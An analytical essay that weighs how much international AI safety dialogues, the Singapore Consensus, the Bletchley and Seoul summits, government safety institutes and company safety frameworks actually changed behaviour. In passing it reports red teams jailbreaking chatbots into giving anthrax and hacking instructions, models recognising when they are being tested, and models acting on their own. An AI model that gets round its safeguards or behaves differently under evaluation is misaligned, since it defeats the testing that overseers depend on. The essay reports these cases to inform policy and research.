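The laboratory's framework came after the Beijing and Venice meetings, and its researchers' citations lead back to both, which is good evidence that the dialogues influenced it. There is less evidence that the laboratory gave up much. It spent time and money testing models, but none crossed a red line, so it never had to hold one back. Anthropic's policy is also a strong rival explanation for the framework, and without the dialogues the laboratory would probably have written a similar one with different labels. The labels have at least lasted into the framework's second version, and in November 2026 Tse and colleagues adapted its red and yellow lines for open-weight models.

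Z.ai gave up more by staging its release, because a delay gives competitors time to catch up. The company also has links to the dialogues. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement, his chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice one, and Tse, who signed in Shanghai, led Concordia's work with Z.ai on the open-weight framework. No public document shows that the dialogues influenced the company, though these are the links one would expect if they had. When Tse and colleagues list the expert reports that call for action on open-weight risks, they name the UN panel's report, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, but not the dialogues' statements. Z.ai would probably have staged the release without the dialogues, since Anthropic's handling of Mythos gave it a more recent example to copy, and a company may also have commercial reasons to sell access to a model before giving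 it away.

It is too early to say whether Z.ai's caution will last. Under the framework it wrote with Concordia, a developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line. Z.ai only delayed GLM-5.3 and eventually published the weights. The rule will be harder to follow when a model does cross a red line and a competitor has already released one just as capable.

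## The Singapore Consensus on research priorities

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities calls for more research, which hardly anyone in the field opposes, whereas the IDAIS statements call for restraint by governments and companies. Singapore's government convened scientists to draft the Consensus in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The two editions show that people from rival countries and companies can write a detailed technical agenda together. There is much less evidence that the agenda has changed what anyone studies or funds.

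An agenda like this could change behaviour even though it binds nobody. A foundation without its own safety experts could base a call for proposals on it, or two institutes could learn from it that they were about to do the same work. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the organisers wanted broad agreement on which areas are valuable, so that research would achieve more. IMDA, the Singapore agency that helps to run the meetings, adds in *International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that countries need to cooperate to make the most of their limited resources.

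### Writing the first edition

An eight-member committee, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, prepared a draft before the meeting. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues' *Singapore Consensus* (2025) says the committee compiled it from 13 existing research agendas and the International AI Safety Report, which the draft complements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI safety institute and the American standards agency NIST had each written one of the 13 agendas. Participants then commented in writing and in person. The meeting lasted one day, and the organisers released the text 12 days later. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls it a "living document" open to further comment.

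This order of events makes it hard to show that the Consensus influenced research. If Anthropic works on a problem in the Consensus, the most likely explanation is that the drafters took the problem from Anthropic.

The first edition divides technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without an AI system's help.
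- **Development** covers deciding how a system should behave, building it, and checking the result. The first step is harder than it sounds, because a chatbot that developers train to win users' approval may learn to flatter them.
- **Control** begins once the system exists. It includes monitoring, off-switches, and ways to track models and AI-generated content as they spread.

### What changed in 2026

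| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Participants | Over 100, from 11 countries | Over 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Guide for policymakers | None | Priorities under seven policy areas |
| Companion report | None | Ten principles for managing AI agents |

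Societal resilience means helping society withstand and recover from the misuse and failure of AI. The first edition covered it in a short section at the end. The Singapore AI Safety Institute explains that the drafters then made it a separate area because a year of growing incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

The 2026 edition is also more specific, especially about open-weight models. The 2025 edition reported that a few dozen steps of extra training could often undo a model's protection against tampering, and it suggested several lines of research. The 2026 edition cites an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's original training data. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning that material later than models protected by other methods. The new edition now treats filtering training data as the hardest safeguard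 to remove.

They also gave more space to models that recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, noticed this so often in one of Anthropic's Claude models that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Another new concern is that companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI without verifying that the supervisor is trustworthy.

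The editors listed their additions but did not explain their cuts. They removed the sections on the science of measurement and on corrigibility (making a system accept correction or shutdown), although the companion report covers ways to interrupt agents. They also removed the section on "model organisms", deliberately flawed models that researchers build to see whether safety methods catch the flaw. A year earlier, in 2025, Tegmark and colleagues had called this work important and cited a survey that found too little of it.

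The seven policy areas are cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. They make the agenda easier for officials to use, since a health ministry can go straight to the research on chatbots and vulnerable users. But the editors did not rank the areas, and they listed about 35 priorities across them without costs or a suggested order.

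### Who took part and what rivals can share

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed to both editions. No large Chinese AI company appears among the contributors in 2025, but employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei took part in 2026. Chinese institutions also gained a bigger role in the drafting. They held five of the fourteen committee seats, up from two of eight, and one of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI.

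Singaporean officials and staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office contributed both times. Researchers from a Chinese state academy and an official from India's technology ministry joined in 2026. Neither list of contributors includes anyone from the US federal government, so although the Consensus brings American and Chinese companies and scientists together, it does little to connect the two governments. All contributors took part as individuals, and the result binds neither companies such as Huawei nor the US government.

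All four founders of IDAIS sat on the 2026 committee, so the Consensus and the IDAIS statements are not independent evidence when they identify the same dangers.

The organisers use the term "area of mutual interest" for research that competitors can safely share. They usually compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. An accident with one company's AI could turn the public against every AI company, so each company gains if its rivals avoid accidents. The clearest example in the 2026 edition is a shared filter that removes bioweapon instructions and child abuse material from training data. Such a filter is easy to share, and no developer benefits from keeping the material.

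A company that offers a rival such a filter has little reason to deceive it, but that is not true of all safety research. Tegmark and colleagues warned that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive, even though evaluators need to know the worst a model can do. The comparison with aviation also slightly overstates how much manufacturers cooperate out of self-interest, because international rules require governments to investigate air accidents.

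Both editions rely here on a 2025 study by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on technical safety. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and contributed to both editions. The argument could still be right, but it would be more convincing if officials responsible for protecting national secrets had reached the same view.

### Whether a list that everyone accepts directs anything

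A sceptic can fairly object that a list everyone accepts rules nothing out and so cannot guide research. A foundation that can fund only one project needs to know which of the 35 priorities to drop. The contributors could not have given it an agreed answer, because the Singapore AI Safety Institute acknowledges that they disagree about how to rank the objectives.

The objection is a little too strong, because the 2026 editors did express doubts about some popular research. They wrote that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, has unclear practical value. They also warned that scalable oversight, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones, could help companies build AI that people can't reliably monitor. A careful funder could learn something from these passages. The agenda also isn't babbling in the game theorists' sense, because the drafters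 changed it when the evidence changed.

Defenders can also reply that the list's main use is to protect collaboration. An American researcher who proposes joint work with a Chinese laboratory may face accusations of helping a rival. It would help to show her manager a published document, with colleagues' names on it, that describes the topic as safe to share. For that purpose, a broad list is better than a ranked one, because a ranking would give some participants a reason to leave.

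This is plausible, and the drafting was an example of such collaboration, since people from Anthropic and Huawei commented on the same text. But permission is useful only if someone acts on it, so stronger evidence would be a joint experiment that a company's lawyers refused to allow before the Consensus and approved afterwards.

The Singapore Consensus itself says that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck, and that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents. It describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature and says the main constraints there are standards and adoption. If this is right, funders could follow the research agenda perfectly and still leave some of the worst current harms untouched.

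### Effects on funding and joint work

Research funding is the most obvious place to apply the five tests. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, made the strongest claim when she told the second meeting that she was "encouraged by offers of funding" for projects prioritised through the Consensus (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026). An offer made because of the Consensus would be direct evidence of its influence. But Teo named neither the funders nor the sums, and no call for proposals explicitly based on the Consensus has come to light.

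Singapore's own spending is weaker evidence of the Consensus's influence than it looks. The national AI programme, AI Singapore, offered up to S$1.2 million per project in its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) for research on four themes, including the control of AI agents. It announced the call 11 days before the first meeting and refused to consider other themes, so the Consensus could at most have affected which applicants won. An evaluator could still easily credit the Consensus with the theme of controlling agents, because the projects were due to start in January 2026, eight months after the Consensus appeared.

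In January 2026 the government also announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (The Nation, 2026) lists responsible AI as one of the priorities. Teo announced the money at a dinner where she also mentioned the Consensus (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*). A mention like this is even weaker evidence than a minister's praise for a summit in a budget speech. *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* (Lee, 2026) reports that the money came from two existing national research plans. "Responsible AI" also covers much more than safety.

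Private funders' priorities also overlap with the Consensus. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is the research agenda of Schmidt Sciences, a large American philanthropy. One of the philanthropy's staff contributed to the 2025 Consensus, so ideas could have reached the organisation that way. In a separate call, Schmidt Sciences offers funding for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, a subject that the 2026 Consensus expanded. The call cites work by Allan Dafoe and Lewis Hammond that the Consensus also cites, so both may have drawn on the same researchers. Before the second meeting, Teo had also predicted that such systems would come up, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*. The drafters were probably responding to the field's existing interest in the subject.

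It is also hard to tell whether the Consensus led to joint testing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its South Korean counterpart have tested whether AI agents can do routine office work without leaking data, and participants from 14 countries joined a Singapore exercise to find similar leaks. Both projects fit the Consensus. But governments had set up an international network of safety institutes five months before the first Singapore meeting, so the two institutes might well have worked together without the Consensus.

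Concordia AI and Z.ai's open-weight framework cites the Consensus, but the framework's first author, Tse, sat on the Consensus committee, and his co-author Oskar Galeev was a lead writer of the 2026 edition. A citation from an outsider who had changed a research plan because of the Consensus would be much stronger evidence of its reach.

The most interesting possible effect of the Singapore Consensus is on policy. In 2025 it proposed that countries and companies share information about serious AI incidents, as aircraft manufacturers do about accidents. In September 2026 a Singaporean minister named incident reporting as common ground between countries (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). A month later, at a virtual meeting of leaders, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international incident-reporting pilot and also pointed to aviation.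 Under his plan, interested countries would agree on categories of incident and exchange reports securely, including reports of near misses (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

Singaporean officials helped to write the Consensus, so Wong's advisers probably knew the idea from there. They also had other reasons to propose it, since Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed in July that their models had acted on their own, and comparisons with aviation are common. Singapore may also have put an existing policy into both the Consensus and the speech. A briefing note that cited the Consensus would help to settle whether the proposal came from it. The pilot would be stronger evidence of change if other governments joined and began to report embarrassing failures.

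The project has at least continued. In January 2026 Teo was still "assessing the need for a second edition", and four months later the organisers held a longer meeting with participants from more countries. How long funders should have to respond is harder to judge. AI Singapore's timetable allowed about eight and a half months from announcing a call to starting projects. At that pace, the offers Teo mentioned in May 2026 should lead to visible projects by about February 2027. The 2025 edition has been public for 19 months, long enough for a willing funder to have run a full round of grants.

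## The Bletchley summit and the institutions that followed it

Like the Singapore Consensus, the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 did not require anyone to take specific action. Defenders of AI summits point instead to what governments created around that time: institutes that test AI models, a network that links them, and the International AI Safety Report. The case for crediting the summit with the report is strong. The case for crediting it with the institutes is weaker, because Britain had already funded the body that became its institute, and the American institute came with a wider White House plan.

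### How the summit came about

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain host a summit on the ethical use of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the idea returned in 2023 with a different subject. That spring Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on its covid vaccine taskforce. The aim was mainly economic. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own AI capabilities and businesses to adopt the technology, though they also spoke of safety and reliability.

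In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who discussed the risk to human existence and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development "was surprising even to them". On 30 May, all three signed the one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Sunak announced the summit, put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, and refocused the taskforce on safety.

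Sunak's May meeting with the company heads, who made their case for a summit in person, almost certainly came before the extinction statement, which appeared with only one day of the month left. He announced the summit within weeks of the statement, which probably helped him justify a decision he was already considering. The private meeting may therefore have influenced British policy more than the public statement with its hundreds of signatures.

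Sunak also had to decide whether to invite China. Hawks in his party opposed the idea, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China accepted the invitation, and its delegation endorsed the declaration.

### What the governments signed

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

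The signatories' promises were much weaker than their warnings. They resolved to identify and understand the risks together, to act on them "as appropriate", and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They would build risk-based policies, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They set no budget or deadline and listed no tests that a model had to pass. The closest they came to a promise outsiders could check was saying that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They met that year in Seoul, though China did not sign the declaration there.

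By the standard of Downs and colleagues, this is about as shallow as an agreement can be. It may still have given the US and Chinese governments a little of the common knowledge that Abraham and colleagues call for, though neither had to give up anything to sign.

On the summit's last day, a smaller group endorsed a second text, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). It covers testing frontier models before and after release. It names ten countries, but not China, along with the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

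Even well-placed people have confused the two texts. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed a joint commitment on testing models before release, but none of the four appears in the testing statement. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, whose staff had advised the British organisers. He also wrote that the commitment would subject models to a battery of tests, but the governments planned only to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". They recognised a growing role for each government in testing models developed in its own country, and expected to work with other governments "as appropriate".

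### What the British institute can and can't do

At the summit Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. The United States announced its own institute the same week. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times put the American institute's 2026 budget at about $10 million, roughly a ninth of the British figure.

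The British institute mostly tests models that companies share voluntarily before release. Its red team simulates attacks to try to make a model do something dangerous. While a reporter watched, the team sent one chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Its leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back.

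Davies is not a neutral judge of his own work, but a developer has confirmed something similar about the American body. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American government testers had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, so this is good evidence that government testing changed the product. But private researchers might have found the same flaws later, and fixing a flaw is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a launch.

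In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published results six days after Anthropic announced the model. But the institute does not learn how companies train their models and has no legal power to demand access.

Members of both Houses of Parliament have criticised this arrangement. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Westminster Brief also records that a month earlier Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that pre-release testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Asked in January which companies had given the institute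 early access, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that it gives no running commentary on such testing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institute missed the problem with Grok or never tested the model.

The White House exposed the same weakness in September 2026, when it asked American developers not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The US government, OpenAI and Anthropic had all endorsed the 2023 testing statement, but it did not prevent any of this. The White House could have claimed to be following the statement,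 which gave governments a role in testing models from their own countries and promised cooperation with other governments only where appropriate.

### New names and new priorities

Both governments redirected their institutes in 2025. In February, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). A ministerial letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, excluded bias and discrimination from the institute's focus. The institute was to concentrate on the most serious risks and test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treated the change as a turn towards defence and national security.

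The British institute's work on severe risks changed less than its new name might suggest. Its staff still study whether AI systems behave as developers intend, whether people can control them, and whether they could copy themselves. In 2026 the AI Security Institute also found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That finding is useful for judging the IDAIS forecast about non-state attackers.

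The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also told it to resist foreign rules that they thought would burden American companies. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny office that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

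The centre still produces tests. In October Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks that it had made with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Congress may also make the centre harder to close. In June a House committee voted for a measure that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

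Around the time of the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. China was not a member, although the Bletchley signatories had resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network. China later formed its own institute. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested one of Meta's open-weight models. A later exercise covered AI agents. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

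Joint exercises are a modest but useful achievement. If two governments test the same model and get different results, they can work out why before they have to rely on each other's tests. They can also share tools, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

### The International AI Safety Report

The safety report has the clearest link to Bletchley, because the governments there commissioned it. Britain provides much of the support, and the secretariat sits in its AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. More staff work at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The writers presented a draft in Seoul in May 2024 and published the first full edition in January 2025. That edition drew on 100 experts from 33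 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali (2025) in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. AI was changing too fast for an annual report, so the writers added interim updates before the second edition in February 2026.

In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. They cited the declaration's passage about frontier risks when explaining this choice, which is a clear, if minor, example of the declaration influencing later work.

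The United States declined to back the final version of the second edition, though Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. Every other country at Bletchley, including China, nominated someone to the advisory panel, as did Mexico and New Zealand. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed drafts, so the report lost little American expertise. The lack of American endorsement still matters if the aim is to give Washington and Beijing a shared view of the danger, because American officials can now say that the report does not represent their government's view.

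It is harder to show that governments have acted on the report, which makes no policy recommendations. Bengio told the news site Transformer that he did not expect the New Delhi summit to produce treaties but hoped for informal coordination, which leaves little evidence.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, like the Singapore Consensus, reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the institutes' present tests less reliable. More funding would help the institutes look for better methods, but it would not by itself fix the tests they have now.

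### The insiders' case and the critics' answer

Velasco and colleagues made the fullest case for the summits in a memo written before the Paris meeting. They argue that the summits filled a gap, because no other forum focused on the most capable AI systems, and that regular meetings kept up the pressure to deliver, as the Paris deadline did for the companies that signed in Seoul. They also say the summits strengthened safety teams inside AI companies.

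The last claim is plausible, since an employee who wants more testing can warn her chief executive that a prime minister will ask about it. But the memo gives no example. Velasco and colleagues describe the memo as a practical guide for decision-makers, not academic research, so perhaps they saw no need for an example. Testimony from the safety teams, or a budget request that mentioned a summit, would make the claim much stronger.

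Several of the 30 authors also worked on the things they praise. Bengio chairs the safety report, Benjamin Prud'homme belongs to its secretariat, and Lucia Velasco later helped write the second edition. Two others worked for Google DeepMind. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows that Henry de Zoete, another main author, is now one of the British institute's two directors. Insiders can know things about a summit that no outsider could, so their account deserves some weight, but it isn't independent confirmation. Even the more detached history by Ritchie and colleagues shares an author, Markus Anderljung, with the memo.

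Critics answer that Britain set up an institute when it needed to pass a law. Sunak said shortly before the summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Kyle, then in opposition, called him an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules. Labour won the 2024 election after promising such rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the new government, which included Kyle, had not introduced them by mid-2025. A year later, the critic in the Lords was still asking ministers to give the institute the power to delay or prevent a launch.

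This record shows that the summit did not lead quickly to British regulation, but not that the summit prevented it. Nobody has shown that a minister shelved a finished bill because Britain had the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers mention the institute when critics ask for tougher rules, which fits the idea that it serves as a substitute, but a minister who opposed a law for other reasons would mention it too. Ritchie and colleagues suggest one such reason, that Labour feared losing investment from American technology companies.

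### What would have happened anyway

The five tests give different results for the four bodies of work.

| | Was it costly? | Was it new? | Does it trace to the summits? | Would it probably exist anyway? | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Yes | Partly, since the taskforce came first | Partly | Yes, in some form | Yes, with more money |
| American institute | Slightly | Yes, but alongside a wider order | Mostly by its timing | Yes, in some form | Yes, with less independence |
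| Network | Slightly | Yes | Yes, to Seoul | Perhaps later | Yes, under another name |
| Safety report | Slightly | Yes | Yes, to Bletchley | Probably not in this form | Yes, without American backing |

The British institute is clearly expensive, but the timing makes it hard to attribute to the summit. The taskforce had £100 million before Sunak announced the summit, and he gave it a safety mission in the same month as the announcement. A single decision, probably influenced by his meeting with the company heads, may have led to both the mission and the summit. Hogarth's taskforce would probably have tested models even without the summit. But a host who wants other governments to act needs something of his own to show them, so the summit may explain why Sunak converted the taskforce into an institute when he did. Cabinet papers from that autumn could settle the question.

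President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI days before the summit. It required the developers of the most advanced models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, which would have needed staff who could understand the reports. Some American testing body was therefore likely even without Bletchley. Cuéllar lists the order among the actions that the summit spurred, along with a draft G7 code of conduct and a UN advisory panel. All three happened around the same time, but governments had been under pressure to respond to AI since the release of ChatGPT a year earlier. The order was also long, so officials are more likely to have timed its release for the summit than to have written it because of the summit.

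Other countries provide a rough comparison. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, often set up with British help. Even if all ten signed the Bletchley declaration, most signatories never built an institute. Australia signed in 2023 but opened its centre only in 2026, after Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, went there to meet government leaders. Practical advice from an existing institute probably did more to persuade Australia than the declaration did.

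The safety report depended more on the summit, which gave governments an occasion to agree to it together. Carnegie's staff had already argued for an international panel of experts, but experts could not have nominated themselves on behalf of 29 countries. Without nominations from governments, the report would have been another academic review.

The institutes have also survived leaders who might have closed them. The British one has continued under three prime ministers from two parties, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American one outlasted Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. It is hard to credit the declaration for their survival, since closing either institute would not have violated it. Better explanations are that worry about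 AI has grown and that any government finds it useful to have people who can test a model.

Those people can now press a prime minister directly. On 30 November 2026 the British institute published its directors' letter to Andy Burnham. The same day Burnham warned that AI could advance faster than human control and called for a G20 deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute had said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham gave up little by making the speech, so a bill giving the institute the right to test models before release would be better evidence that its warnings had changed what his government does.

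## The Seoul company commitments and whether they were kept

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised more than governments had at Bletchley, and much of it was easier to check. Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve have published the safety framework they promised. Most of the frameworks are vague, and at least three companies have weakened theirs. The pledge probably made some companies publish a framework sooner, but there is no good evidence that it made any company hold back a model.

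### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, reproduces the full text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It would explain how it chose the thresholds and define them so that people could tell whether a model had crossed one. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

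The promise to stop could be very expensive, because a company that abandons a finished model loses what it spent on training and its competitors may overtake it. But the signatories kept a good deal of freedom. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can set them at levels it doesn't expect its models to reach. It can withhold details that would reveal too much commercial information. It can also change its approach, including its rules on when to stop, if it explains the change publicly. Rishi Sunak nevertheless said that the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

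Sixteen companies signed in Seoul. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), only days before the deadline. The organisers had approached several Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu AI signed there, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge in similar language.

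### Who published a framework

The table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Signed in Seoul and published a first framework afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Signed in February 2025 and have a framework | Magic, Nvidia |
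| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The 60% success rate (twelve of twenty companies) overstates the pledge's effect because three of the companies had already published frameworks before the summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its framework just days before the summit, so the summit may have affected its timing. Of the other thirteen original signatories, seven (54%) went on to write one.

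IBM summarised the AI governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document is a plan for severe risks from frontier models. The promise to publish a framework was not conditional on having a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. This matters because companies in the last two rows might reply that the commitments cover only such models, and that they have none.

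Hardly any company that missed the deadline has published a framework since. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve frameworks by May 2025, and the early 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still counted twelve. Once the Paris summit was over, the remaining companies apparently felt little pressure to publish.

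*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported in its first version, in November 2025, that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and its June 2026 version repeats the finding. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, has since come closer to meeting the commitment by releasing an open-weight framework with Concordia AI in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline. That document describes what developers in general should do, so whether it counts as the company's own commitment is debatable. Even if it does, seven of the twenty companies have still not done what they promised.

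### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that some companies met the deadline with documents that left out the hard parts of the promise. Nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft do all three. So at the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had published the core of what they promised, and half of those already had frameworks before Seoul.

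Stelling and colleagues, who all worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the quality of the twelve frameworks in much more detail. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best framework on each criterion, so a company could score three times the median by copying promises that its competitors have already made.

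The gap is widest on governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices combined score 75% there, against a median of 20%. Most companies named no senior executive responsible for risk, though banks have long had one and appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough. On the analysis of risk, even the best practices reach only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best framework came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of these good scores reflect how easy it is for a company to promise a lot about dangerous models when it never expects to build one.

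The scoring criteria describe an ideal that the Seoul signatories never agreed to, and many concern things that the Seoul text barely mentions, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company broke most of its promises. But the signatories did agree that people should be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and most of them fell short on this. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. They tended to write that a risk must not be "severe", or must remain "acceptable", without giving conditions for judging whether it was.

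The exact ranking deserves less trust. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The two differ largely because Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also covered what companies publish and do elsewhere.

The three companies with frameworks before Seoul average 29% in the SaferAI study, and the nine others average 16%. The comparison isn't a fair test of the summit, because the early companies had longer to revise their documents and were closer to building dangerous models. It does suggest that Seoul led to more frameworks, but not especially thorough ones.

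### Missing documents and weaker promises

xAI has the poorest record among the leading developers. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August, six months after the deadline. In July, between the two, it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's abilities and test results, although it had undertaken to share such results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded thresholds for cyber abilities in the draft, and that the final version no longer contained them. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outside testers try to defeat its safeguards.

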